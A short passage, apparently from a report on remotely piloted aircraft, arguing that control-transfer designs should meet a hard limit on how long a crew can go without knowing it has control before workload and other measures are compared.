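For a whole transfer, it makes more sense to set limits on the measures where failure is most dangerous and report the others separately. A programme might require that no crew go more than five seconds during an approach without knowing it has control, then compare workload, briefing and mission loss among the designs that meet this limit. Station A could not then make up for failing the limit with an easy workload. The five-second figure would need testing, since CNAS (2025), a US think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational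 performance. A limit based on how long the aircraft can safely fly unattended would be easier to defend than a round number.
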